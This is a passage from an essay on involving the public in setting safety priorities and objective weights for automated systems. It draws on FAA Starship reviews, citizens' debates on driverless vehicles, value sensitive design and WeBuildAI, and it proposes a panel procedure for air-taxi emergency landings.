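The order of the aims can determine who hears the aircraft. Suppose an existing route exposes 10,000 people to noise, and an equally safe new one would expose 3,000 different people. The third aim favours the existing route and outranks the fourth, which favours the new one. The government consulted on its priorities before adopting them, so people could comment on a ranking of values as well as on individual routes. But the ranking mainly concerns how noise is distributed. It treats safety as a single condition and leaves open how to weigh a passenger's life against a resident's.

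### Rocket launches in the United States

SpaceX's Starship rocket has gone through a series of public reviews. The FAA has to assess the environmental effects before it changes the company's licence to launch from Boca Chica, Texas. The FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site* includes the latest proposal and the earlier reviews.

| Proposal | How the public took part | Result |
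|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 launches a year (2024–25) | Two comment periods, three meetings, thousands of comments | The FAA revised its assessment and approved the 25 launches |
| New launch paths, some over Florida, and Starship landings at Boca Chica (2025–26) | One comment period of about a month, 27 comments, the only meeting cancelled | Approved with no new licence conditions |
| Another landing path and emergency landing areas in the Pacific (2026) | 22 days, 37 comments | The FAA found no significant impact |
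| Up to 456 launches a year (from October 2026) | Five online meetings, comments until 7 December 2026 | Undecided |

The second review, the FAA's *Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for Updates to Airspace Closures* (2026), came closest to the question of who bears the risk. It summarises comments from people who feared that debris could fall on Gainesville, in northern Florida, and on the university there. They wanted maps of the exposed population. The FAA replied that SpaceX must meet the safety rules for its licence, and that possible debris areas are chosen to avoid populated regions. Another commenter objected that the assessment gave conclusions without the modelling data, assumptions or input files. The FAA did not mention releasing them in its reply.

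The FAA's definition of a substantive comment makes it hard to argue about values. The agency considers a comment substantive if it challenges the facts or analysis, identifies a missing effect, develops an alternative, or offers specific information that may bear on the decision. It considers a personal preference not tied to a specific topic non-substantive. Someone who writes that the debris model underestimates the risk to Gainesville would probably get an answer, but someone who writes that nobody should face that risk for a commercial launch might get only the FAA's earlier reply to general opposition, which was that it "recognizes the public's input on the proposed project".

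Commenters also asked for fewer launches, limits on launch times, and other splashdown sites. The FAA answered that it needed to consider only alternatives that met the purpose of the proposal, which included frequent launches. It approved the new paths on 12 February 2026. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* notes that opponents may appeal to a federal court.

None of these reviews allowed changes to the casualty limits or to the rules for when a safety system must end a flight. Both are set in the licensing regulations. If the FAA follows its advisory committee's recommendation to review the launch risk criteria, people could comment on the limits when it proposes a new rule.

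Opportunities to speak also vary between reviews. For launches from Kennedy Space Center in Florida, the FAA's *Starship-Super Heavy LC-39A Final EIS* (2026) records four meetings in person and one online. For the proposed 456 launches, the FAA moved every meeting online, where each speaker has up to three minutes.

### Citizens' debates on driverless vehicles

Public debates on driverless transport have used a different method, in which a varied group meets to learn about the subject before giving an opinion. Missions Publiques (2019), a French organisation that runs public deliberations, counts more than 1,200 participants since 2017 from 24 cities and territories, including Lille, Aachen, Salzburg, Manchester and Washington, D.C. Each debate lasted a full day, with six working sessions, four short films and written information. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' debate on driverless vehicles*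 reports that nearly 700 people took part in the 2019 round.

Fifteen cities in North America, Europe and Asia used the same procedure and selected participants from different walks of life. The 945 participants were generally optimistic about automated vehicles, but their trust fell as the level of automation rose. Polis' *Lille's citizens share their views on driverless mobility* reports that 60% of the participants in Lille looked forward to driverless transport, although they also had concerns.

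Lille wanted to use the results of the debates in its new transport plan. Missions Publiques' *International Citizens' Dialogue on Driverless Mobility* presents the debates as a starting point for further discussion, which left cities and companies free to decide what to do with them. The debates covered the future of transport broadly. In a related European exercise, the JRC's *A participatory journey about Connected and Automated Vehicles promises* found that citizens concentrated on the environment, accessibility, pleasant cities and jobs. These topics matter to transport planners, but an engineer can't use them to decide how much weight a system should give a pedestrian's life.

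The debates, airspace consultations and launch reviews covered routes, noise, launch plans or general policy, and did not let the public set an automated system's objective. The UK consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars came closer, because people could comment on the principle about shifting risk between groups of road users, but developers still set the weights.

### Designing with the people affected

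Value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s, addresses the design itself. Its practitioners identify the people a system will affect and the values at stake, interview or observe those people, and examine which technical features support or obstruct each value. They return to the first two steps when the answers change. The method includes "indirect stakeholders", who never use a system but live with its effects, such as people under a flight path.

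One of its techniques sorts features into dams and flows. A dam is a feature that some people oppose so strongly that designers should avoid it, even if most people would accept it. A flow is a feature that many people welcome. In 2010 Friedman and five colleagues applied this technique to wireless pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. They asked 13 patients to judge eight mock-ups of systems to protect the devices from hackers. The patients disliked some designs that would have worked, for reasons including safety and self-image. The researchers suggested developing several systems to suit different people.

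A dam is like a hard limit, and a flow is like a benefit that should get weight in the objective. But the technique does not specify how many objectors make a dam or how much weight a flow should get. Unlike the patients, residents cannot each have a different system, because the same aircraft flies over all of them.

### Building an algorithm by vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went on to produce the numbers, working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations serving people in need. Someone had to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Choosing the nearest one might save a volunteer a long drive, but one farther away might serve a poorer neighbourhood.

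Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's employees took part. Each participant built a model of how she would decide. She could write a scoring rule herself, or compare possible recipients two at a time and pick one from each pair. A computer then inferred from her picks how much weight she gave each factor. She examined the resulting models and chose the one that represented her better. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count.

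When a new donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using the Borda count. Participants do not need to vote again for each donation, so the method is attractive for decisions that software must make in seconds.

*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Taking part led them to see the process as fairer and taught them more about algorithms, and the resulting algorithm distributed donations better. The exercise also revealed inconsistencies in the charity staff's decisions. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small organisation whose stakeholders largely shared a purpose. Passengers and residents would have more to disagree about, and choosing a bad landing site does far more harm than misallocating a donation.

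An air taxi would also need a different final step, because the winner of a Borda count can change when a losing landing site is removed. One option is to average, before the flight, the weights people give to different factors.

Later projects have adopted parts of the idea. In the budgeting process that *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes, citizens voted on an algorithm's settings before it chose which projects to fund. They decided how to split the budget between individual votes and shared goals, and how much each goal would count. Citizens therefore set the weights in the objective of a system in real use, though its decisions were about money, not lives. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests letting AI models contributed by different people rank options as the charity's stakeholders did. Its researchers have not tried this, and they kept control of the systems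 they did test.

### A procedure for an air taxi

The steps below combine the methods above with the comparisons that Lepird used to learn experts' weights. The combination is untested as a whole, and each step would need a trial before a regulator relied on it.

1. **Present outcomes.** Engineers simulate the proposed service and an independent team describes the results in plain terms. These would include deaths over a century of flights in the city, counted separately for passengers and people on the ground, and the number of diversions. Participants do not have to read code.

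2. **Sample both groups.** The regulator draws half the panel by lot from likely passengers and half from people who live or work under the routes. Quotas can keep each half varied. For its dialogue in five European countries, *What Type of Self-Driving Vehicle Do Citizens Imagine?* recruited a quarter of its participants from people over 65 and equal numbers of men and women. It also set a quota of 20% related to health conditions, which would matter here because some people cannot move quickly out of a landing aircraft's way.

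3. **Elicit trade-offs.** After a day of learning and discussion, each person chooses between pairs of outcomes. Suppose service X would kill 12 passengers and two people on the ground, while service Y would kill nine passengers and four people on the ground. Someone who prefers X has a weight w above 1.5 for a death on the ground. She then compares X with service Z, which would kill nine passengers and three people on the ground. If she prefers Z, her w is between 1.5 and 3. She sees this result and can correct it.

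4. **Translate the answers.** Analysts find the median weight in each half of the panel and use the two medians as the ends of a range. If the medians were 0.9 for passengers and 1.8 for people on the ground, the taxi in the opening example would land in the park at either end. Objections strong enough to count as dams become proposals for hard limits, such as a maximum yearly risk for any one resident.

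5. **Test the rule.** Engineers run thousands of simulated emergencies at both ends of the range. The panel meets again to consider those in which the two ends lead to different landings, or in which the limits leave no response at all.

6. **Publish and answer.** The regulator publishes the range, the limits, the simulated deaths in each group and any dissent. For each recommendation it accepts or rejects, it gives its reasons in writing. The regulator does this itself, so that the company seeking approval does not sort the objections.

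7. **Revisit.** A new panel meets every five years. It meets sooner after a fatal accident, a large rise in traffic, or a software update that would move a weight outside the range.

How much power the panel has depends on the law behind it. If the regulator only has to read the recommendations, the panel is a careful form of consultation. If the regulator must adopt a range that both halves of the panel support, people are represented in the decision. Giving each half a full veto would be riskier, because an aircraft needs some rule to follow even if the two never agree. In that case, the regulator could set the range within existing limits on individual risk.

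### Objections and replies

Engineers may doubt that ordinary people can set weights for such a technical system. WeBuildAI partly answers this doubt, since people from four groups built models they recognised as their own. But their confidence doesn't show that the models were accurate, and they knew far more about food donations than most people know about one-in-a-million risks. The respondents in EASA's drone survey reacted more to the steps on a scale than to the size of the risk. A panel should therefore answer some questions twice, once as a probability and once as a number of deaths. If the answers differ widely, the analysts should widen the range and report the uncertainty.

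The population under a route also changes after the panel has met. If a tenth of residents move away each year, newcomers make up about 41% after five years. They may have moved there knowing about the flights, but some will have had little choice of where to live. Holding panels regularly partly solves this problem. New routes are a harder problem, because an operator can move the risk to people who were not represented on the panel. A panel drawn from every district the taxis could serve would be less tied to one set of routes, and a significant route change could trigger a new panel.

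Well-organised groups can dominate an open consultation. In an earlier consultation on Edinburgh's flight paths, more than a quarter of almost 4,000 responses came from Fife, according to The Courier's *Airport chiefs say they will listen to Fifers*. Drawing names by lot stops a group from gaining seats by campaigning. But a group may be well organised because the change affects it most, and a random sample of a whole city might include nobody from its streets. Half the panel should therefore be people who live under the routes. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) would choose participants by the urgency of their claim, then its legitimacy, then their power. This order would put a small group under the final approach ahead of a large group with little at stake.

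Another way to protect minorities is to let each group get its preferred outcome in a share of decisions that matches its size. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) develops a ranking rule for proportional decisions made in sequence. Proportionality over time suits budgets or food donations better than emergencies, because if an air taxi lands on a neighbourhood and kills people, sparing that neighbourhood in the next emergency does not help them.

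Delay is a more serious objection. The Scottish consultation took 14 weeks and was only one stage of the process. UK proposals that began under older guidance have until the end of July 2031 to reach the CAA for a decision. The CAA has been looking for ways to simplify the process. The British Gliding Association agreed that the CAA could merge the first two stages, but objected that saving effort for those who propose changes does not make the process more transparent (BGA, 2025).

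A panel on emergency priorities need not delay every route, because one rule can cover all of a service's flights. The panel could meet while engineers tune and test the software, a process that took fifteen months for the early versions of ACAS X. Holding fewer panels and giving each one real influence would also avoid what *The Right to AI* (2025) calls participation fatigue, in which people tire of being consulted repeatedly without seeing any result.

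Different cities may also choose different weights. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture was designed to take its rules from whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, so software can handle some variation. *The Right to AI* suggests combining local choice with common guidelines. A national regulator could set the hard limits and a permitted range of weights, test the aircraft at both ends of that range, and let each city choose a weight within it.

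This works while a flight stays inside one city. Suppose one city sets w at 1 and its neighbour sets it at 2. An air taxi in trouble near the boundary would count a death in the first city as half as bad as a death in the second, so it would tend to come down in the first. Each city would then have a reason to raise its weight to push emergencies across the boundary. Cities that share flight paths should therefore agree on one weight for everyone below those paths, with a panel drawn from each city.
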